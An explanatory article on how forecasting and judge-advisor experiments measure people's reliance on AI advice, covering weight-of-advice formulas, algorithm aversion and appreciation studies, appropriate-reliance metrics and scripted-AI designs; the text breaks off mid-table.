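# Forecasting experiments as a measure of human reliance on AI, and what they leave out about sequential decisions and time delays

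## How a forecasting experiment measures reliance on AI

Reliance on AI is the extent to which a person's decision follows an AI system's advice. The term describes behavior rather than feelings, so a clerk who distrusts a system but follows its advice because she is short of time is still relying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust on similar grounds. Researchers in psychology, computer science and management study reliance because people now take AI advice on matters such as health and education, where following bad advice and ignoring good advice can both do harm.

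Forecasting experiments are one of the standard ways researchers measure reliance on AI. A person predicts something, sees an AI's prediction of the same thing, and predicts again. The researcher records how much the person's prediction changed.

### One participant and her two answers

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), asked people how likely it was that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016. Suppose a participant answers 60%. She then sees a forecast of 20%, labelled as an algorithm's estimate, and changes her answer to 50%. She has moved a quarter of the way from her first answer to the advice. This fraction, called the weight of advice, is the usual measure of reliance in such studies. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully.

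Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design, in which a "judge" answers a question, receives advice and answers again. They developed it to study how people use advice from other people. Studies with an AI as the advisor multiplied only around 2020, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. The design needs the first answer because a researcher who saw only a final forecast of 25% could not tell whether the participant had followed the advice or had believed 25% all along.

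Whether the participant was right to move is a separate question. Tesla delivered 76,230 cars, so every point she moved toward 20% improved her forecast, and she would have done better to move further. Underreliance is following advice less than its quality justifies, and overreliance is following it more. Appropriate reliance means following advice when doing so improves the decision and setting it aside otherwise.

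A single outcome seldom shows which of these a researcher is looking at. Another question was whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice was 12%, and the event happened on 29 December. Anyone who lowered their forecast toward 12% lost accuracy, but that alone doesn't show overreliance, since about one in eight events that a good forecaster puts at 12% do happen. Telling the cases apart requires many questions, or separate knowledge of how good the advisor is.

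### Why researchers choose forecasts

A forecast is a number, so a change of mind has a length. A yes-or-no answer registers only when it flips. The world also supplies the correct answer in due course, and the researcher can then score everyone against it. If the event really lies in the future, no participant can look the answer up, and no language model can have memorised it from its training data. Finally, the experimenter can set how accurate the AI is, or hold the advice constant and change something else about it. (Fixing the AI's answers in advance has costs of its own.)

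These advantages are not all available in the same experiment. Participants can't find out during the session how a future event turns out, so an experimenter who wants them to learn how good the advisor is has to use past cases with known outcomes. Quite a few experiments of this kind therefore ask for estimates of hidden facts. In each of the 160 rounds of *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), for instance, participants look at a photograph of a face, state the probability that the person was over 21, see the recommendation of an "AI Assistant" and may then revise their estimate. These experiments keep the same structure of two answers with advice in between.

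The design also measures only what people do with advice that is already in front of them. Someone who gives displayed advice a lot of weight may still not bother to request it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates the use of advice from the decision to ask for it. Participants play city managers who make forecasts. In one block of the game, recommendations appear automatically. In another, participants must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI.

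### An experiment with real chatbots

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) let participants converse with a chatbot, which gave the researchers less of this control. They recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded 161 who failed an attention check or never engaged with the chatbot, leaving 991. Each earned $5, and the researchers awarded three $100 prizes at random among the top ten forecasters.

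Participants answered six questions about the end of December 2023:

- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average
- the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea across the Mediterranean that month
- the hash rate of the Bitcoin network, a measure of its total computing power
- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide
- the number of AI papers on a large preprint server that month
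- the dollar-rouble exchange rate

Participants could enter any number. They had to send their chatbot at least one message, and beyond that could use it as much as they liked.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. Two of them ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a new OpenAI model, without internet access. One was instructed to act as a "superforecaster", the name for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It was to start with how often similar things have happened (the base rate), adjust for the case at hand, and state its uncertainty. The other, the noisy assistant, was instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model that was instructed not to give forecasts. When the researchers put the six questions directly to the two GPT-4-Turbo versions, the superforecasting one was more accurate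 on all six. On the question about Mediterranean arrivals, its forecast was off by 20%, and the noisy assistant's was off by 471%.

The researchers measured how far each participant's forecasts were from the truth, trimmed extreme values, and divided by the control group's standard deviation. Lower scores mean better forecasts.

| Chatbot | Mean error, all six questions | Mean error without the hash-rate question |
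|---|---|---|
| Control (no forecasts) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Noisy | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant cut error by about 24% and the noisy one by about 28%, with no significant difference between the two. The hash-rate question accounts for much of this unexpected tie. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast in the noisy group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and therefore much nearer the truth. Without that question, the error reductions become 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the noisy one, but Schoenegger and colleagues ran this second analysis after seeing the data. Both assistants beat the control with or without the question, but the superforecasting assistant's lead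 over the noisy one depends on excluding it.

The control group had a weak chatbot, so the percentages do not compare people who have an AI with people who have none. The researchers say they cannot rule out a harmful effect relative to unaided forecasters from their data, though they think one is unlikely.

It is still strange that a deliberately bad advisor helped so much. On the question about flights, participants with the noisy assistant had a mean error of 0.03, against 0.15 for those with the superforecasting assistant, although the noisy assistant's own direct forecast was 46% too high and the other's was within 4%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with an assistant may itself make people deliberate. The noisy assistant may also have helped by preventing extreme errors. When people can type any number, a few who are wrong by a factor of a thousand can dominate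 the average, and even a forecast that is 46% too high can steer them away from such answers.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures accuracy, not reliance. The researchers describe no forecasts on the six questions from before the chat, so there is no initial answer to compare with the final one. A participant may have copied the chatbot's figure, or may have argued with it and reached a better one. Ibrahim and colleagues see this as a general difficulty, because the judge-advisor design requires a clear separation that a free conversation does not provide between what the person contributed and what the AI contributed.

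Participants did not see any outcomes, since all the data were collected on 21 November 2023, more than five weeks before the questions resolved. They could not compare an assistant's forecasts with the results or adjust to its record. This limits what the experiment can show about continued use, because the best-known finding in this field concerns what people do after they have seen an algorithm make a mistake.

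### Two classic results that seem to conflict

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people abandon an algorithm once they have watched it make mistakes, even when it makes smaller mistakes than they do. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They used application data to predict how real past students had ranked in their class, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data.

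The experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first group made 15 forecasts and got feedback after each one, the second saw the model's forecasts with the true results, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. All participants then had to choose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for ten further forecasts, each of which earned a dollar if it was close enough to the true result. They could not switch between forecasts.

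The model was the better bet in every condition. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a second task, which asked participants to rank US states by airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Among those who saw both records, 83% had watched the model beat the human, and they too were less inclined to bet on it. Among these people alone, the effect is significant in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. The exception is the smaller of the two airline studies, but its replication with 1,036 participants did find the effect. People who had seen the model's record were also less confident in it. In the first study, their average confidence in the model was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no record. Seeing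 their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Four years later, Logg and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used the judge-advisor design and gave everyone the same advice under one of two labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that either "an algorithm" or earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. The weight of advice averaged 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The gap reappeared for forecasts of pop-chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and for predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to guess the result of the attraction study, and on average they predicted the reverse.

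The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is feedback. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the advice had been. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly varied whether participants saw the algorithm's record and kept the rest of the task the same, so their data link the loss of confidence to seeing that record. As Logg and colleagues point out, the groups in those experiments that had not seen the record either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. The review section of *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites another experiment, by Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in which judges relied less on algorithmic advice after seeing it err.

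Reliance also depends on the alternative to the algorithm. Most participants in *Algorithm Aversion* chose between the model and themselves, whereas *Algorithm appreciation* mostly compares an algorithm with other people. Logg and colleagues tested the effect of this difference using the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, without the feedback. They found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own judgement. People's attachment to their own opinion therefore explains part of the resistance to algorithms, though without feedback most participants still chose the algorithm.

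The all-or-nothing choice probably also affects how much aversion a study finds. A participant who must hand over ten forecasts at once cannot follow the model only in part, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. But the format cannot cause the aversion by itself, since the 88% and the 66% come from the same kind of forced choice.

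Much of the conflict arises because the two papers make different comparisons. One compares how people treat the same algorithm before and after seeing its record, and the other compares how they treat the same number under two labels. Both findings can be true of the same person. People can also prefer algorithmic advice and still rely on it too little. In the photograph task, the advice was one pound off the truth, yet people moved less than halfway toward it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also cites work that traces some of the inconsistent findings to how researchers describe the human and the algorithm.

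### Three claims to keep apart

A study of reliance may claim that an effect exists, that it has a certain size, or that it holds in a specific setting outside the experiment. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that an effect exists requires the least evidence. Random assignment, enough participants and preferably a replication are sufficient, and an artificial task is not a serious problem. *Algorithm Aversion* makes a good case that, under some conditions, seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it.

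The size of the measured effect depends on nearly everything the experimenter held constant. The 24–28% in the chatbot experiment would change with a different control group, and it did change when one question was dropped. It also comes from a 2023 model. At the end of 2025, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* still described the evidence on whether language models match human forecasters as mixed, but a stronger or weaker advisor would give a different figure either way. Pooling many studies is of limited help, because an average over different situations does not estimate the effect in any one of them. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (a standardised difference of −0.21). Responses varied with the label and the domain, and they argue that the resistance is often an artifact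 of how researchers study it.

The third claim concerns transfer, or whether the result also holds in a stated real setting. It needs evidence from that setting or from one that is similar in the respects that matter, including the people involved. The Tesla question comes from an experiment in which Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks and advice to 301 members of the online public and 70 professionals in US national security. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups had the algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differed in more than expertise, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But it does show that a weight of advice measured in an online sample could badly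 overstate how far an intelligence analyst would move toward the advice.

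## Calculating reliance and judging whether it was right

Written as a formula, the weight of advice is:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A forecaster who starts at 30%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 50% has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight on the advice is 0.5. If she moves away from the advice to 20%, her weight is −0.25. If she overshoots it and ends at 80%, her weight is 1.25.

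The formula gives unstable results when the advice is close to the first answer. Suppose the first answer is 30% and the advice is 32%. A final answer of 31% gives a weight of 0.5, 29% gives −0.5 and 35% gives 2.5, although these small changes may have nothing to do with the advice. If the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to drop the case.

A common remedy is to discard cases with a small gap and clip the remaining values to the range from 0 to 1. The forecaster who reacted against the advice then gets a 0, the same as someone who ignored it. Clipping can also make random variation look like reliance. Suppose a person whose first answer is 30% ignores the advice of 32%, but her second answer varies at random, so that it is 31% half the time and 29% the other half. Her average weight is correctly 0 before clipping, but 0.25 after it.

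### The best weight

A weight of 0.5 may be overreliance or underreliance, depending on how accurate the AI is compared with the person and how similar their errors are.

Take forecasts of some quantity, and suppose that neither the person nor the AI is systematically too high or too low. The person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the AI's have one of 10. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, her final error is (1 − *w*) times her own first error plus *w* times the AI's error. When the two errors are independent, the mean squared error is

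$$400(1-w)^2 + 100w^2$$

The slope of this curve is −800(1 − *w*) + 200*w*, which is zero at *w* = 0.8. In general, the best weight on the AI is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the person's and the AI's error variances, which here is 400/500, or 0.8.

If the errors correlate, the mean squared error gains a third term, 2*w*(1 − *w*) times their covariance. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, and the whole expression simplifies to

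$$400 - 600w + 300w^2$$

This is lowest at *w* = 1, so the person should now copy the AI's answer, because her own contains no information that would improve it.

| Weight on the advice | Mean squared error, independent errors | Mean squared error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 112 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

If their errors are independent, the forecaster who moves halfway to the AI's forecast does far better than she would alone but worse than if she had copied it, so moving halfway is underreliance. To do better than copying, she would have to give the AI a weight between 0.6 and 1. If the AI's errors had a standard deviation of 40 instead of 10, the best weight would be 400/2,000 = 0.2. Moving halfway would then be overreliance, and would raise her mean squared error from 400 to 500.

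The correlated case matters because people and AI systems often draw on the same information. Two forecasters who have read the same misleading report will err in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts does not cancel the error. In this example, the best weight exceeds 1 when the correlation is above 0.5 (at 0.7 it is about 1.18). A participant who moves past the advice is therefore not always making a mistake, but a researcher who caps every weight at 1 cannot see this.

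People can also reach the same average weight in ways that differ in accuracy. Someone who gives independent advice a weight of 0.8 on every question has a mean squared error of 80. Someone who copies the AI on a random 80% of questions and ignores it on the rest has the same average weight but a mean squared error of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 160.

### Two weights from the same data

Before comparing people's weight with the best one, a researcher has to settle on what their weight is. The city-manager experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows how much can depend on the method. Its 69 participants completed the game as a university course assignment, with 32 main rounds each. In six of these rounds they saw a single piece of advice, which came with the label of a municipal "enterprise AI", a personal AI or a human expert. The researchers summarized the same rounds in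 two ways:

| Source of advice | Average weight of advice | Fitted weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) |

For the first column, they calculated the weight of advice in each round, left out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, clipped the values to between 0 and 1, and averaged them. For the second, they found the single weight that predicts everyone's final forecasts with the least squared error.

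The cutting is not what separates the columns. Without it the averages for both AI sources stay at 0.38 and 0.41, and the human expert's rises only to 0.45. The difference comes from the squares. If *d* is the distance from the first forecast to the advice and *m* is the distance the person moved, the fitted weight is

$$\frac{\sum d\,m}{\sum d^2}$$

which is an average of the individual weights *m*/*d* in which each round counts in proportion to *d*². Suppose a participant covers 20% of the way to advice that is 10 units off and 70% of the way to advice that is 100 units off. Her average weight is 0.45. Her fitted weight is about 0.70, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first. The fitted weights for the two AI sources are higher than the averages, so participants must have covered a larger share of the distance when the distance was large. That could be quite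 sensible, since a first forecast that is hundreds of units from the advice may have been a guess.

The choice of summary affects the conclusion. The researchers' model treats a weight as a sign of how accurate the person believes the advice to be. A person who thinks the AI's error variance is a quarter of her own will give it a weight of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, as in the example above. By the same reasoning, a weight of 0.65 for enterprise AI implies that participants thought it more accurate than themselves, while 0.38 implies that they thought it less accurate. The order of the three sources also changes, but this means little because the intervals overlap widely and each source appeared with different tasks in a fixed order. Readers can't compare a study that reports only one of the two summaries with a study that reports only the other.

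One advantage of fitting is that it works with several advisors at once. When participants saw both AIs together, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. The researchers also tried giving the enterprise advice an error equal and opposite to the personal AI's, so that the two averaged to the true outcome. Participants' final forecasts were still off by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted, a difference that could easily be chance. The weight people keep on their own first forecast helps explain why so much error remained. At a weight of 0.35, a first forecast that is 60 units off leaves the final one 21 units off, even if the errors in the advice cancel.

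### Answers that are either right or wrong

Many studies of reliance use questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. People can't move partway toward the AI's answer on these questions, so researchers count how often they match it or switch to it. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. If a person and an AI disagree on 40 of 100 questions and the person switches on 20 of them, the agreement fraction is 80%, but 60 of those 80 answers already matched the AI's before the person saw them. The switch fraction is 20% of all questions or 50% of the disagreements, so a study has to state which it means.

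Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that do try to measure appropriate reliance, and found two main ways of counting it. The older one looks only at the advice and the final answer. Anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice has overrelied, and anyone who ends up wrong after right advice has underrelied. The newer one, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, also takes the first answer into account. It produces two rates:

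- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older count | Newer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
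| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Wrongly relied on self |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Rightly relied on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Wrongly relied on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Rightly relied on self |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

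The newer count is the better measure of reliance. The older one counts a person as overrelying even if she had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the AI give the same one. Both of the newer rates are necessary, because someone who copies the AI every time scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while someone who always ignores its advice scores the reverse.

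Both counts score people by how each case turned out. This is reasonable for a hotel review, where the evidence is on the page, but it works badly for forecasts such as the one about sanctions, because people who follow good advice are counted as overreliant whenever the outcome is unlucky.

### How much people rely and how well they choose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often each source is right in each kind of case. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is the ideal decision-maker's, so a person who follows the AI more often overrelies and one who follows it less often underrelies. They then measure how much performance suffers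 from a wrong level of reliance, separately from how much it suffers when people follow the AI in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 routine questions and 30% of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the AI yields 45 + 15 = 60 right answers, and always ignoring it yields 40. The baseline is the better of these two scores, 60, since anyone could reach it without looking at the questions. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the routine questions and the person on the unusual ones, so the appropriate level of reliance is 50%. This yields 45 + 35 = 80 right answers, which is the benchmark.

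One participant follows the AI on all the routine questions and 20 unusual ones, 70 in total. She overrelies, but she gets 45 + 6 + 21 = 72 right. Another participant follows it on exactly 50 questions, which is the appropriate level, but picks them without considering whether they are routine or unusual. He gets only 50 right and would have done better to copy the AI on every question.

Guo and colleagues measure the two problems by adding an intermediate benchmark, which is the best score anyone could get with the participant's own level of reliance:

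$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{\text{benchmark} - \text{intermediate benchmark}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{\text{intermediate benchmark} - \text{participant's score}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

The woman in the example has a reliance loss of (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4 and no discrimination loss. The man has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of (80 − 50)/20 = 1.5.

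The distinction changed how a well-known experiment was interpreted. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve people's results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people overrely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants therefore needed help recognizing the AI's bad answers, and persuading them to trust it less would have done little good.

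The same analysis can show that an experiment had little chance of detecting the effect it was designed to test. In a study by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing from also having the human answers. When the benchmark is this close to the baseline, both losses also become unstable, for the same reason that the weight of advice does when the advice is close to the first answer.

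The benchmark is hard to estimate. If every question in an experiment is unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, so a simple calculation treats the ideal decision-maker as if she knew in advance who was right, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues used this calculation for their main results, but report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar questions together, which gives a lower and more realistic benchmark.

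A greater limitation for forecasting is that the framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, while forecasters can blend the two. In the earlier example with independent errors, the better of the two choices has a mean squared error of 100 and the best blend has an error of 80, so a benchmark without blending would set the standard too low. Guo and colleagues leave the extension to continuous answers for future work.

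### Shortfalls depend on the benchmark

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they picked the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. An explanation of that answer then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which ended at 48.8%. The students had read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their 49.8% accuracy after seeing its answer was about 26 points lower than that, which looks like severe underreliance.

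But the 76% is a rough average of separate tests of two models, not the AI's accuracy on the puzzles the students saw. DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, had solved 87.9% of a standard test set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model from Anthropic, had solved 10 of 16 puzzles. The students' puzzles were chosen to be relatively hard. Each of the two sessions also ended early once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, so students' answers affected which puzzles they reached.

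A supplementary analysis of 206 trials allows a fairer comparison. After seeing the AI's answer, students were right in 70 of the 108 trials in which the AI was right (64.81%) and in 33 of the 98 in which it was wrong (33.67%). Overall, the AI was right in 52% of the trials and the students in 50%. The students missed 38 right answers by not following the AI, but avoided 33 of its mistakes. Copying it every time would have gained them about two percentage points, so most of the 26-point shortfall seems to come from the choice of benchmark.

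In follow-up experiments, Cohen and colleagues fixed the benchmark by choosing ten questions per group of which the AI had answered six correctly. One of these experiments had 80 students answer LSAT questions. All of them saw the AI's answer, and three of the four groups saw something in addition:

| What students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
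|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first rate plus 0.4 times the second. Always copying the AI would give rates of 100% and 0%, and an accuracy of 60%. Compared with copying, students who saw only the AI's answer lost 22.5 points by rejecting right answers and gained 11 by correcting wrong ones. The group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, but that may not hold for other tasks. In a similar experiment with 100 students and the visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no form of support was significantly better than the answer alone.

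### What the measures take for granted

These measures share three assumptions:

- The person has a first answer of her own.
- She sees the advice once, at a known moment.
- The researcher can score each decision by itself.

The students in the LSAT experiment gave no first answer, so some of those who "chose the AI's answer when it was right" would have chosen it anyway, and their rates describe accuracy more than reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did ask for a first answer, but asking for one may change what people do. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked some participants to predict, before seeing an AI's assessment, whether a defendant would be re-arrested, and showed others the assessment together with the question. They found no clear difference in accuracy. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found less reliance loss among those who had answered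 first, though slightly more discrimination loss. A judge-advisor experiment may therefore make people look better at deciding how much to rely on AI than they are when they don't have to answer first.

Outside such experiments, there may be no single piece of advice to compare an answer with. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a language model that presents arguments for two options and recommends one. If a user accepts its arguments but chooses the other option, it is unclear whether she has relied on the model. For longer work, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, or following its influence from one message to the next.

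People may also never see the advice. In the ten rounds of the city-manager game that required a code for the personal AI's forecast, participants often didn't see it. With four-character codes, they obtained the forecast in 50.7% of rounds. With ten-character codes and eight seconds, they tried in 42.0% of rounds and succeeded in 19.6%. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these ten rounds, and three did every time. When both forecasts appeared automatically, the personal AI's forecast had a weight of 0.28. If participants gave it the same weight whenever they obtained it, its average weight over all rounds with the hardest code would be about 0.055.

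Scoring each decision by itself requires an agreed right answer, which advice about careers or relationships seldom has. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such advice by whether users reach their goals, if necessary days or weeks later. They count relying on the AI and not getting the desired outcome as overreliance, so someone who follows good advice and has bad luck would have overrelied by this definition. Scoring decisions separately also makes sense only if one answer doesn't change the next problem. That is true of a list of forecasting questions, but a shopkeeper who follows an AI's advice to order more stock this week will face a different decision next week because of it.

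## What is lost when the task is abstract and the AI's answers are fixed

Researchers who want to score every decision separately usually want to control the advice too. Many experiments on reliance therefore use controlled outputs, which are AI answers whose content, accuracy or stated confidence the researcher fixes in advance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that seven only simulated an AI. The other 15 used an actual system, but its answers may still have been fixed, since researchers can generate a model's responses beforehand, choose among them and edit them. Twenty of the 22 experiments relied on laypeople or crowd workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

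### Why researchers fix the answers

A live AI system tends to make its mistakes on hard questions, where people are also least sure of themselves. If participants follow many of these mistakes, the researcher can't tell whether the advice was persuasive or the questions were difficult. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided this problem by preparing good and bad advice for the same questions. Their 400 participants each answered two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT and estimated the contents of two jars, one with 403 chickpeas and the other with 856 jelly beans. After each answer, they saw advice the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad advice on each LSAT question, so the question's difficulty can't explain any difference in how people responded to the two.

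Because the advice was prepared in advance, Bo and colleagues could also vary how they presented it. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a disclaimer, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted. The fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

Fixed accuracy also gives participants something stable to learn. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked through ten questions in each of three tasks. The scripted assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

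Since each AI answer is plainly right or wrong, the researchers can calculate how far this belief should move. For the first answer in a task, the formula is

$$\text{change in belief} = \frac{x - b}{n + 1}$$

Here *b* is the participant's belief, *x* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *n* is how firmly she holds her belief, expressed as a number of answers already seen. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and *n* is 10. One wrong answer should lower her belief by 0.7/11, or 6.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated *n* by asking participants in advance what they would believe after a right answer and after a wrong one. On average, participants changed their beliefs in the correct direction but only about half as far as the formula requires, which would be 3.3 points in this example.

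Biswas and colleagues argue that they could not have measured this with a live model, because its accuracy shifts with the wording of each request. That is a good reason to script the answers, but their script ties each accuracy level to a single task, so differences between tasks could come from either the accuracy or the task itself. The researchers reply that every participant had to experience several accuracies so they could see whether beliefs carry over. Rotating the three accuracies among the three tasks would also have allowed this. And an assistant that is right on 30% of yes-or-no grammar questions is less accurate than random guessing, which makes it an odd stand-in for a product people choose to use.

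### A game with two boxes

An abstract task is most useful for showing that a mechanism exists, because it leaves fewer competing explanations. Naito and Shirado (2026) took this approach in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, which reports four experiments with 1,305 people. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

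The participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. She reads that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't learn the prediction before choosing, and nothing she does can change the contents.

Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone, whatever is in it. But a person who thinks the AI has foreseen her choice may treat that choice as a clue to the contents. If the prediction matches her choice with probability *p*, the expected payoffs on this reasoning are

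$$\text{only Box B: } 3p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$$

Taking only Box B then looks better when *p* is above two thirds.

No AI made predictions in any of the experiments. In the first, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar and took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 45.0% for the AI and 15.3% for a random generator. Some participants in the second experiment first exchanged messages with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck, and that was instructed to end by claiming to know what they would do. This made no detectable difference, with 42.0% of them taking only Box B.

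The AI label clearly had an effect, but the reason for it is less clear. Participants in the second experiment thought the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. At that rate, the clue-based reasoning gives $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both, and it favors Box B alone only above two thirds. People who gave up the dollar also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took it did. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people have a stronger tendency to act as they expect themselves to, but they did not vary this tendency experimentally.

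The AI's scripted prediction also determines how costly the behavior looks. Naito and Shirado report that it reduced earnings by 10.7–42.9%. Under either script, about 43% of people give up a dollar by taking only Box B, an average loss of about 43 cents. People who take both boxes earn $4 if the AI always predicts that they will take only Box B, and $1 if it always predicts that they will take both. The average loss is therefore 10.7% of $4 in the first case and 42.9% of $1 in the second.

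The third experiment put the problem into three everyday scenarios. In one, the participant has interviewed for a job at a company that uses an AI to predict which candidates will also interview elsewhere and makes offers only to the rest. The company's decision is already final when an equally attractive company invites the participant to an interview. Declining this interview corresponds to leaving the dollar behind. The other two scenarios involved a free mobile-data coupon and a low-paid freelance task. Each of the 303 participants read all three scenarios, one with an AI's prediction, one with a human expert's and one with no prediction.

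| Setting | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money game, first experiment | 41.0% | not tested | 26.0% (random wheel) |
| Money game, second experiment | 42.0–45.0% | not tested | 15.3% (random generator) |
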